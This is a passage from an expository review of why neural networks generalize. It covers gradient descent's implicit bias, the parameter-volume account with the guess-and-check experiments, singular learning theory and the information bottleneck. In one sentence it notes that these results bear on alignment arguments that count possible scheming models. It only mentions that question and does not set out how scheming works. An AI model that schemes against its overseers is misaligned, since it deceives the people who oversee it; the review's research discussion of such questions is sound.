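| 1,000,000 | 0.0000011 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
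| Limit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction approaches its limit only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can help long after the training error has reached zero.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects the theorem to the margin bounds described earlier. Of the many directions that may separate the classes, gradient descent picks the one for which those bounds guarantee the lowest error.

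The theorem covers linear classifiers. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) describes an extension to deep linear networks, but adds that the bias of gradient descent is not entirely understood even for simple linear classification. The result also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues note that changing one weight at a time maximizes a margin measured with a different norm, and that Adam changes the bias too. Networks trained with Adam also generalize, so this margin cannot be the whole explanation.

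### A bias that no norm describes

The maximum-margin classifier is also a minimum-norm solution, because it has the smallest weights that keep every w·xᵢ at 1 or more. In 2020, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a counterexample to the hope that gradient descent minimizes some norm in every architecture.

The task is to fill in the missing top-left entry z of a 2 × 2 matrix. The other entries are 1 (top right), 1 (bottom left) and 0 (bottom right). A linear network learns the matrix as a product of square weight matrices. Any value of z fits the known entries, and z = 0 gives the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent can instead push z toward infinity:

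1. Every matrix that fits has the determinant z·0 − 1·1 = −1.
2. With suitable starting weights and tiny steps, the determinant never changes sign during training. Suppose it starts out positive.
3. A positive determinant means that z times the bottom-right entry is larger than the product of the two off-diagonal entries, which training pushes toward 1.
4. Training also pushes the bottom-right entry toward 0, so z has to grow without limit. By the time half the sum of squared errors is 0.0001, z is above 68 in absolute value.

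A matrix with a huge entry is large in every norm, so gradient descent is not minimizing any of them here. But the matrix gets ever closer to rank 1, where its rows are multiples of each other, so a preference for low rank would fit this case.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* proposes an optimizer-based account that does not rely on a norm. Each update follows the average of the gradients from all examples, which is largest in directions where many examples agree. In the paper's toy dataset, four training examples share one feature, and each also has a feature of its own. Gradient descent from zero moves the shared feature's weight four times as fast as the others, so it ends at 0.8 and they end at 0.2. For a new example with the shared feature and an unfamiliar one, the model's prediction has size 0.8, while the correct answer has size 1. Weights of 1 on the four individual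 features and 0 on the shared one would fit the training data equally well but predict 0 for the new example.

### Counting weight settings

The rival account starts from the parameter–function map, which matches each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that this map is strongly biased toward simple functions, regardless of how the network is trained.

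A network small enough for every parameter setting to be counted shows the effect. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its two inputs and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If each of the nine parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 settings. The network can compute all 16 possible functions of its two inputs.

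| Function | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 11,458 | 58% |
| Always 1 | 5,100 | 26% |
| OR (at least one input is 1) | 281 | 1.4% |
| Copy the first input | 273 | 1.4% |
| AND (both inputs are 1) | 164 | 0.8% |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1) | 10 | 0.05% |

Suppose the training data map (0, 0) to 0 and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Only OR and XOR fit, and 281 of the 291 settings that fit compute OR. Drawing settings at random until one fits therefore returns OR 97% of the time. OR gives the right output for (1, 1) only if the true function is OR, so the bias towards simple functions helps only when the true function is simple.

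The same idea leads to a guarantee for networks of any size. Suppose someone draws weights at random and keeps the first network that fits all n training examples:

1. A network with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. On average over training sets, such networks that nevertheless fit the data therefore take up at most a share e^(−εn) of the parameter space.
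3. If all the fitting networks together take up at least a share V, the chance of drawing one with an error above ε is at most e^(−εn)/V.
4. Setting this chance to δ gives ε = (ln(1/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The formula resembles the countable-hypothesis bound, with volume replacing the prior. It also passes the random-label test. Each network produces exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no labelings of the training inputs, so V averages 2^(−n) for random labels. At that value the bound is about 69%, which is worse than guessing. The bound is useful for true labels only if the networks that fit them take up a share of the volume far larger than 2^(−n).

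In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with this kind of sampling. The Bayesian probability of a function given the data is its share of the parameter settings that fit the data, which is 97% for OR in the example. Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD finds each function about as often as this probability predicts, so the optimizer is not the main source of the bias. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison relied on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

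On the toy dataset with a shared feature, the two methods agree on average but still differ. If we draw the model's six weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the draws that fit the four training examples, the average prediction for the new example has size 0.8, the same as with gradient descent. But individual draws vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.1, and 23% of them get the sign wrong. Here the parameter space favors the shared feature, and gradient descent removes the variation.

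### Training without gradients

Experimenters have tried to separate the two accounts by removing parts of SGD. According to Peleg and Hein, Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed in 2022 that full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch randomness, can perform about as well as SGD when explicit regularization is added. The noise from random batches is therefore unnecessary, but the experiment kept the gradients, which are most of what the optimizer account relies on. The added regularization may also push training toward low curvature, as the noise does in SGD.

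*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a wider comparison of 11 gradient methods and 2 methods without gradients for training VGG13, an image network. All the trained networks generalized far better than a linear model, although their accuracies differed.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) went furthest in removing the optimizer's influence. Its "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests whether the network classifies all the training images correctly, and starts over if it doesn't. The method never moves through the parameter space, so it can favour good solutions only if they take up more of that space than bad ones. The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with training sets of 2 to 32 images. The same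 network could also fit its training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet the networks found by guessing did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that this last comparison included only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without this matching, they say, SGD would do much better, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. If part of SGD's contribution is reaching low-loss solutions, the matching removes some of the effect under study.

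Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found a second problem. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitted to the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, but 96.3% from the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops with a narrow margin. Guess and check gives the same results at any weight scale, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class a ReLU network predicts.

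This result partly supports both accounts. Random drawing alone gained 33 of the 46 percentage points by which SGD beat chance, so the parameter space favors networks that generalize. But properly initialized SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random drawing. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by random drawing, it improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted the training data perfectly. Networks as good as those SGD finds must therefore take up only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data. This weakens Wilson's claim that almost any search will find a simple solution.

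Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets on pairs of classes such as bird and ship. SGD generalized better as the networks got wider. Width hardly changed the accuracy of guess and check or its chance of fitting the data, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Greater depth made guess and check worse and left SGD the same or worse, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

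Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width, based on networks with equal normalized loss. Peleg and Hein showed that another reasonable way of normalizing the loss reverses the trend. Average test accuracy avoids this problem because it needs no normalization.

### Two theoretical results on random networks

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Yotam Alexander and colleagues studied the question for matrix factorization, in which a network learns a matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without nonlinear units. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the factors get wider, but better as the number of factors grows. They describe the width result as the first case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

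A 2 × 2 matrix with one unknown entry shows why both can happen. If the matrix is the product of a single column and a single row, its rank is 1, and the three known entries determine the fourth. If it is a product of very wide random factors, each entry is a sum of many random terms. By the central limit theorem, the four entries become independent, so the known ones don't help predict the unknown one. Multiplying many random matrices of fixed width instead brings the product close to rank 1, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and these differences compound. Depth therefore helps here when the true matrix has low rank.

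Peleg and Hein measured the opposite effect of depth. Their networks learned image classes from at most a few dozen examples, and extra depth need not bring random networks closer to the right function for that task. They suspect that depth would help guess-and-check given more data, but they could not test this.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, published in October 2026, prove a more favorable result for ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings between −M and M that fit the data to within a small tolerance. The theorem assumes that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely matches the true function. It then holds for any W above w and any D of at least d. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network misses the tolerance is at most about

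w·d·W·D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof uses the volume argument above and finds a lower limit for V by "lifting" the small network into the large one:

1. Give w units in each layer nearly the same weights as the small network. Small deviations are harmless if its output is stable.
2. Give the remaining units strongly negative constants and tiny weights from the first group, so that they always output zero.
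3. All the weights that lead out of these silent units can then take any value, because they multiply zero.

With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, the large network has about 10 million weights, but the lift restricts only about 100,000 of them. This makes V far larger than it would be if every weight were restricted. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had already used the same idea for noiseless data and weights limited to a discrete set of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to corrupted labels and continuous weights.

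The theorem's upper limit is far from practical values. If the small network has depth 3, the bound in this example is vacuous without well over 300,000 training examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The guarantee is even weaker for corrupted labels, because the bound is then at least about W times the fraction of labels that are wrong. At a width of 1,000, it is already vacuous when 1% are wrong. The paper contains no experiments on image or text data, and Madhow and Wang describe the random learning rule as unrealistic.

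Their bound also grows with W, so it limits the harm from extra width but doesn't explain why wider networks do better. For a fixed amount of data, the guarantee disappears as the network gets wider, which makes the bound compatible with the result of Alexander and colleagues.

### What is undecided for large models

Guess and check quickly becomes impossible as the number of examples grows. A random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. A strong bias toward simple functions would not solve the problem. The volume bound can guarantee a 10% error rate with 50,000 examples even if the fitting networks take up only about e^(−5,000) of the parameter space, but finding one by chance would then take about 10^2171 attempts. The test is therefore impossible to run even where the volume hypothesis would fully explain generalization.

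For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced random sampling with other gradient-free searches and found similar generalization, but they acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Unlike random sampling, a search that improves an existing network step by step can add a bias of its own.

Infinitely wide networks provide another indirect test, because the average prediction of all random networks that fit the data has an exact formula, given by the Gaussian-process kernel from the section on infinite-width limits. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, this kernel with pooling was only about two percentage points less accurate than a basic trained network. The parameter space alone seems to account for most of the accuracy at that scale. But the kernel benefits from averaging, which removes the variation that makes single random networks unreliable.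 When the predictions of trained networks were also averaged, they were much more accurate than the kernel's. The comparison also provides little evidence about networks of finite width whose features change during training.

Researchers therefore don't know how much of large models' bias toward simple functions comes from the optimizer, or whether that share grows or shrinks with scale. In the small experiments, only SGD benefited from width. If this holds for large models, counting weight settings would miss part of the improvement that comes with size, which would be a problem for alignment arguments that count possible scheming models. Language models are harder to analyze because text is partly unpredictable, so their loss does not reach zero. "All networks that fit the data" then has to mean all networks below some chosen loss, and the answer may depend on that choice. Researchers can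 still estimate the volume of low-loss weight settings around a particular trained network, which singular learning theory measures with its learning coefficient.

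## Singular learning theory

Over the past two decades, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of the volume of low-loss weight settings. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner whose model has many weight settings for the same function. SLT replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller, and so shows how a model with a huge number of weights can generalize. But Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, who leads much of the work on applying SLT to deep learning, says that it does not yet explain why real networks generalize.

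### The usual penalty and why it fails

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every weight setting and multiplies it by the probability which that setting gives to the training data. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. If the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answers, n examples multiply the prior φ(w) by exp(−n·L̂(w)). The free energy adds this up over a whole model, or over one region of its weights:

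F = −log ∫ exp(−n·L̂(w)) φ(w) dw

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. For simple models such as linear regression, the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation, gives F ≈ n·L̂(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the best fit and d is the number of parameters. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows to a width of about 1/√n in each of the d directions, so only a share of about n^(−d/2) of the weight settings remains plausible. The penalty term, (d/2) log n, is the negative log of that share.

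The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 parameters, so this penalty is half of 1,649,402 times log 50,000, or about 8.9 million. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of log 10 per image, or about 115,000 for all 50,000 images, so even a perfect fit could reduce the loss by only that much. The formula therefore ranks the network far below guessing, although the network classifies 86% of new images correctly.

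The formula requires a regular model. Murfet explained to Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that in a regular model no two weight settings give the same predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions. A model that breaks either condition is singular. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) attributes singularity in neural networks to symmetries, such as scaling up the weights into a ReLU unit while scaling down the weights out of it. Murfet accepts this as a first approximation but finds such symmetries uninteresting because they exist nearly everywhere in the network. The theory is useful because some solutions leave more weights free than others.

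### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. Watanabe's free energy formula uses both:

F = n·L̂(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

where w₀ is an optimal weight setting. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the usual penalty.

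A network with two weights illustrates the difference. Suppose it computes w₁·w₂·x and the right answer is always zero. Its excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum possible, is then proportional to w₁²w₂². If one weight is zero, the excess loss is zero whatever the other weight is. The table compares this loss with three others, for weights between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Best settings | λ | m | Share of settings with excess loss below 0.0001 | Penalty at n = 10,000 |
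|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (regular) | One point | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 9.2 |
| w₁² | A line | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 4.6 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | One point | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9% | 4.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 2.4 |

The last penalty is ½·9.21 − log 9.21. All four models have two parameters, so the usual formula would give each a penalty of 9.2. The third row shows that a model can be singular even when its best setting is a single point, if the loss rises slowly enough around that point.

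When the excess loss is locally a sum of squares of separate weights, λ is half the number of squares. The objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against flat minima does not apply to λ, because rescaling a network's layers can change the constant c but not the exponent λ.

The free energy formula leads directly to a result about test error. F is the negative log of the probability that the learner gave to all the data so far, so its rise from n to n + 1 examples is the learner's loss on the next example. On average that rise is

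L(w₀) + λ·(log(n + 1) − log n) ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n

For a learner that averages the predictions of the whole posterior, the expected excess test error is λ/n, a result Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam cites from Watanabe's textbook. The multiplicity changes this only by a smaller term, so halving λ roughly halves the excess error. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the expected excess is (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the draws disagree about individual examples.

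### Jumps between solutions

The first two terms of the free energy grow at different rates, so the balance between accuracy and simplicity depends on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has λ = 4, and solution B has λ = 5 but a loss 0.01 lower. If we ignore constants, B overtakes A when 0.01·n exceeds log n, which happens at about 650 examples. At 100 examples the posterior favors A by 37 to 1, and at 2,000 it favors B by about 240,000 to 1.

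SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior just tightens around one point. Murfet told Filan that this difference in how learning proceeds is the main thing he wants people to know about the theory.

The theorem describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it sees more examples, whereas researchers usually study how a network changes during training. Murfet said explicitly that inferring one from the other has no rigorous justification. If the inference holds, training should also pass through distinct stages, which experiments can check.

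### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, but the volume formula suggests a way to estimate it near a trained solution w*. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ and each setting gets a weight of exp(−nβε), where ε is its excess loss, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Solving for λ gives

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L̂(w) near w* − L̂(w*))

The factor β, usually 1/log n, flattens the posterior so that the samples spread out. In practice, researchers:

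1. start at the trained weights w*;
2. take many small gradient steps with random noise added to each, plus a pull back toward w* that keeps the samples in its neighborhood;
3. average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.092 in the loss gives a λ̂ of 100. The result is called the local learning coefficient because it describes one solution rather than the whole model. It depends somewhat on the step size and the strength of the pull, both of which the researcher chooses.

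Murfet said that until about 2023 his group had doubted that the predicted transitions happened even in toy systems. The group then found them in small models and moved on to text-trained transformers with about three million parameters. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues reported in 2024 that these transformers go through four or five stages, learning different things in each. According to a summary by coauthor Liam Carroll, in-context learning (the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier text in the same input) emerges in discrete stages, and probing the local geometry of the loss reveals them without prior knowledge of the model or the data. The loss curve itself shows little, and Murfet said that inferring stages from its small bumps is like reading tea leaves unless one already knows the stages are there. He also said it was unclear whether the prediction matters for very large models.

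In an experiment that bears more directly on generalization, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated λ for networks that had learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some of these networks find a general method and others memorize the answers. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes λ̂ as tracking the description length of the algorithm each network had learned. This supports λ as a measure of complexity on a task where the correct algorithm is known.

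Vaintrob singles out a more recent study by Garrett Baker and colleagues at Timaeus, an organization that applies the theory to AI alignment. The study measures susceptibilities, a physics term for how strongly a system reacts to a small outside change. Here the system is a network and the change is a shift in its training distribution. Timaeus has also linked related quantities to individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, and was preparing a measure of how single inputs affect a model. Researchers can use these tools to study what a network has learned, but not to test whether a low λ is the reason it generalizes.

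### What a low learning coefficient leaves unexplained

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argued that SLT does not explain generalization. A network's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter–function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, including those of models that generalize badly, so they cannot explain what makes neural networks generalize well. To conclude that a low λ leads to good predictions on limited data, one must also assume that low λ goes with simple functions and that simple functions suit the problem.

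Skalse illustrated this with a model that has 15 weights and learns polynomials of degree at most four. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the only training example, x = 1 with y = 1. Skalse claimed that λ is lower for f(x) = x⁴, the more complicated solution.

The example does not work as stated. For any true polynomial that the model can represent, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is always 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, so the free energy formula slightly favors the constant function. But Skalse's general point is correct, and a model with a single weight w that predicts (1 − w²)·x⁴ shows it. If the true function is x⁴, the excess loss near w = 0 is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4. If the true function is zero, the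 best weights are 1 and −1, the loss around them is quadratic, and λ is 1/2, so the zero function is more complex than x⁴ by the theory's measure even though it is simpler.

Murfet replied that he was unsure which function had the lower λ in the polynomial example, but agreed that such models exist. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, whereas λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a given model. In his view, λ was never meant to measure how complicated a function is in itself.

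He then split the puzzle of generalization into two questions:

- How can an overparameterized model generalize well at all, when the usual penalty says that it shouldn't?
- Why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalize well in practice?

Murfet thought that SLT comes close to settling the first question, apart from some technical conditions and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. He conceded that it leaves the second almost entirely open, because an answer would need some ingredient specific to neural networks, and the theory had few. Researchers had values of λ for some networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming results for deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded however many layers there are. Murfet argued that SLT reduces the second question to why neural networks on natural data have a low loss, a low λ and a low ν.

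Skalse called that reduction relevant and nontrivial, and said that Murfet's concession on the second question was exactly the criticism the post had meant to make. They still disagreed about how much the first question matters. Skalse thought it would not puzzle any Bayesian, and expected more progress from studying the parameter–function map, as in the volume hypothesis of the last section. Foré objected that studying this map also means studying singular models, so it could count as part of SLT.

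Both sides also expected λ to correlate with simplicity in real neural networks, as the modular addition result suggests. Murfet accepted that introductions to the theory had misled people, and he had met researchers who believed it had solved the second question. He said the theory's value for now was in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure.

### Bayesian learning and SGD

Skalse did not object that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, because the two seemed similar in experiments. Peleg and Hein's later results weaken that reason. SGD from ordinary starting weights made less than a quarter as many errors as drawing random weights until a network fit the data, which is a form of Bayesian learning.

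A Bayesian learner could also find some functions that SGD could not. A pseudorandom function comes from a short program, but no fast algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. A large enough network has weights that compute it, so a Bayesian learner would eventually put most of its posterior on such weights. SGD is a fast algorithm, so if it could learn such functions, standard cryptography would be insecure.

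Neither argument rules out a close relationship on ordinary data. Carroll called the relation to SGD "certainly an open question" but insisted that the role of singularities in Bayesian generalization is proven. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, ICLR 2026) models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that if SGD settles into a stable distribution around a solution, that distribution is effectively a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which nearby regions SGD can reach. This would justify using λ to describe where SGD lingers once it has found a region, but it explains much less about which region SGD finds first.

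The clearest statement of SLT's limits came in a 2026 discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. A reader asked whether SLT hadn't already explained why SGD on overparameterized networks generalizes. The reply began, "I don't think SLT explains why SGD on overparametrised nets generalises." Murfet almost certainly wrote it, since the writer refers to an old comment of their own that treats the question at length, and this fits Murfet's answer to Skalse, which also distinguishes showing that generalization is possible from explaining why it happens. He predicted that the gap would seem smaller in time, because the Bayesian probabilities of different regions would turn out to govern SGD's paths to a significant degree, but he said the work needed to support this prediction was still to be done.

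### Whether the neglected terms are small

The free energy formula is exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity with the model held fixed. Murfet warned Filan that the terms the formula leaves out could prevent phase transitions even in toy systems.

The two-weight models show roughly how large the errors are. With a uniform prior and no sampling noise, the exact penalties at n = 10,000 are 9.5 for the regular model and 3.0 for w₁²w₂². The formula gives 9.2 and 2.4, so it still ranks the two models correctly. But even with perfect sampling, the estimator λ̂ gives 0.39 for the singular model instead of 0.5, and raising nβ from about 1,000 to a million only increases it to 0.44.

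The posterior also concentrates slowly at the most singular point. With 10,000 examples, 18% of the posterior lies in the square where both weights are below 0.1 in absolute value, and with a trillion examples, only 69% does. This supports another of Skalse's criticisms, that one cannot assume such points dominate at realistic data sizes.

Large networks could be much worse, since the neglected terms can grow with the number of weights. For the Inception network to beat guessing, λ log n has to stay below 115,000, so λ has to be below about 10,600. Neglected terms of 0.1 per weight would add up to 165,000. They would cancel if they were the same for every solution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

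Vaintrob makes this objection in detail. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's prediction grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The singularity also has to be exact. Suppose the excess loss is w₁²w₂² plus a regular term, 0.000001·(w₁² + w₂²). With 10,000 examples, the regular term changes n times the loss by at most 0.02, so the singular description still works well. With unlimited data, though, only (0, 0) is optimal and λ is 1, as in a regular model. A useful singular description may thus hold only in a middle range of data sizes, where Watanabe's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

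He gives two cases in which he thinks the singular description fails. For networks learning modular addition with squared error, a mean-field calculation gives a free energy of roughly a fixed amount per hidden unit, and experiments confirm it. No neighborhood of a singular point produces that amount, and λ must be a rational number, which the amount is not.

The other case is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes a useful prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, most of them fall off gradually, with the i-th value near i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 1,000th and 1,001st values both round to 0.0631, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the prediction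 is then wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy. He left out most of the mathematics for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

A critic in the 2026 discussion, who is working on a proof of generalization with Vaintrob, argued more bluntly that generalization means guessing correctly from few examples, and that a limit of unlimited data is the opposite of overparameterization. The critic guessed that Bayesian networks already favor the right functions well before the neglected terms become small, and was confident of this for extremely wide networks but less so for ordinary sizes. The critic also doubted that λ̂ comes close to the true λ.

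Murfet, who appears to have written the replies here too, rejected the description of SLT as a theory of infinite data. He argued that most of its mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss, and that Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples in which the predicted effects appear without enormous samples. He added that physicists use expansions of this kind all the time, and that only experiments can show where they are valid. The critic answered that one can also estimate the neglected terms or work out special cases by hand, and challenged him to commit to opposite predictions. So far, Murfet's examples show that the expansion can work at moderate data sizes in small models, and Vaintrob's first case shows that it can fail in a network that learns features.

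The experiments on training stages do not depend on who is right. Vaintrob admires them but calls them thermodynamics, because λ̂ is analogous to heat capacity in physics and can be measured whether or not a singularity is responsible for its value. A change in λ̂ during training can still reveal a change inside the network that doesn't appear in the loss curve, but it doesn't confirm Watanabe's formula at that scale.

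## How the theories were replaced and what survived

The theorems behind the eight explanations covered so far still hold, and researchers have reproduced most of the effects the explanations were based on. But in nearly every case, the claim to explain why ordinary networks generalize did not last. Researchers disagree about whether this record shows repeated failure or slow progress. A ninth explanation, the information bottleneck, belongs in the comparison because researchers seriously challenged its central claims within a year.

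### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarize an input while keeping what matters for a prediction. It relies on mutual information, I(A;B), the average number of bits that knowing A provides about B. If X is the input, Y the label and T the activity of a network layer, the best summary minimizes

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

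where β sets the value of a bit about the label relative to a bit about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers of tanh units, to learn a yes-or-no rule on 4,096 possible inputs. To compute the information, they sorted each unit's output, which always lies between −1 and 1, into 30 equal intervals. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting."

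In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, and the compression phase disappeared. They traced the difference to how mutual information was measured. An ordinary network adds no noise to its continuous outputs, so the true mutual information between a layer and the input is generally infinite. The measured values were finite because the outputs had been grouped into 30 intervals.

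For example, suppose a single tanh unit multiplies its input by a weight w, and the input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The measured information is 1.7 bits for w = 0.05, 4.9 for w = 1, 2.0 for w = 10 and 1.2 for w = 100. Large weights push most outputs into the two outermost intervals, so the measured information falls toward one bit, although the exact output still determines the input. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading as the weights grow.

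Saxe and colleagues also found similar compression with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. In some networks, either compression or generalization occurred without the other. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) adds that nobody had derived the supposed link between SGD's noise and compression.

Later evidence was mixed. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed results on both sides and showed how much they depend on the estimation method. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) confirmed both phases on MNIST, but for a type of network designed around the information bottleneck. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after fitting.

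In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks whose units had only two possible outputs. Compression late in training was common, but its relationship with generalization varied with the task, architecture and regularization. Compression therefore occurs in some networks, but the claim that it prevents overfitting has little support.

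### Nine explanations compared

The years of prominence below are approximate. "Refuted," "restricted" and "absorbed" have the same meanings as in the first section.

| Explanation | First stated | Prominent in deep learning | Main challenge | Kind of replacement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1971 | Before 2016 | 2016: networks memorize random labels | Restricted | Valid for small classes; measures what networks can represent |
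| Weight norms and margins | 1996 | 2015–2017 | 2019: bounds grow with more data | Refuted as a predictor, restricted as a guarantee | Vacuous at practical scale |
| Flat minima | 1997 | 2016 | 2017: rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions | Refuted as a general rule | Effect of step size on curvature well understood; link to test error open |
| PAC-Bayes and compression | 1990s | 2017 | 2019: many versions share the weakness of uniform convergence | Restricted | Informative for large language models; does not explain why networks are compressible |
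| Neural tangent kernel | 2018 | 2018 | 2018: features stay fixed | Absorbed | One of two infinite-width regimes; used for fine-tuning and data attribution |
| Double descent | 1989 | 2019 | 2023: the curve depends on how researchers count parameters | Absorbed into regression theory for linear models | A phenomenon that theories have to reproduce |
| Simplicity bias of the optimizer or the parameter space | 2017 (optimizer), 2019 (parameter space) | 2017–2019 | 2020: gradient descent need not minimize any norm; 2024: SGD beats random drawing | Restricted | Both contribute in small experiments; shares unknown for large models |
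| Singular learning theory | By 2009 | About 2023 | 2023: the theorems also cover models that generalize badly | Restricted | Shows that very large models can generalize, not why networks do |
| Information bottleneck | 1999 | 2017 | 2018: compression depends on the activation function and the measurement | Refuted as a general rule | Compression common; no consistent link to generalization |

Apart from the tangent kernel and the two accounts of simplicity bias, every idea in the table was more than ten years old when it became prominent in deep learning. The main challenge usually followed within four years. Progress sometimes continued after the challenge. For example, PAC-Bayes researchers produced their tightest image bounds and first language-model bounds after 2019.

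### How explanations lost ground

Some guarantees failed quantitatively. A vacuous bound may only need a better proof, as the progress of PAC-Bayes bounds shows. Norm-based bounds had a more serious problem in some experiments, where they grew with the training set while the real error fell. Improving the constants cannot fix this, because the bounds move in the wrong direction.

Sharpness, mutual information and parameter count have a different weakness in that each depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the network. Dinh and colleagues showed this for sharpness by rescaling weights. Saxe and colleagues showed something similar for mutual information using a family of linear networks that compute the same function, and therefore generalize identically, but differ in measured information about the input.

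Researchers then removed the arbitrary choice from the sharpness measure by using adaptive sharpness, and from the compression measure by using binary networks. In the new tests, neither sharpness nor compression correlated reliably with generalization. The original correlations may have come partly from the arbitrary choices, although the later tests also used different networks.

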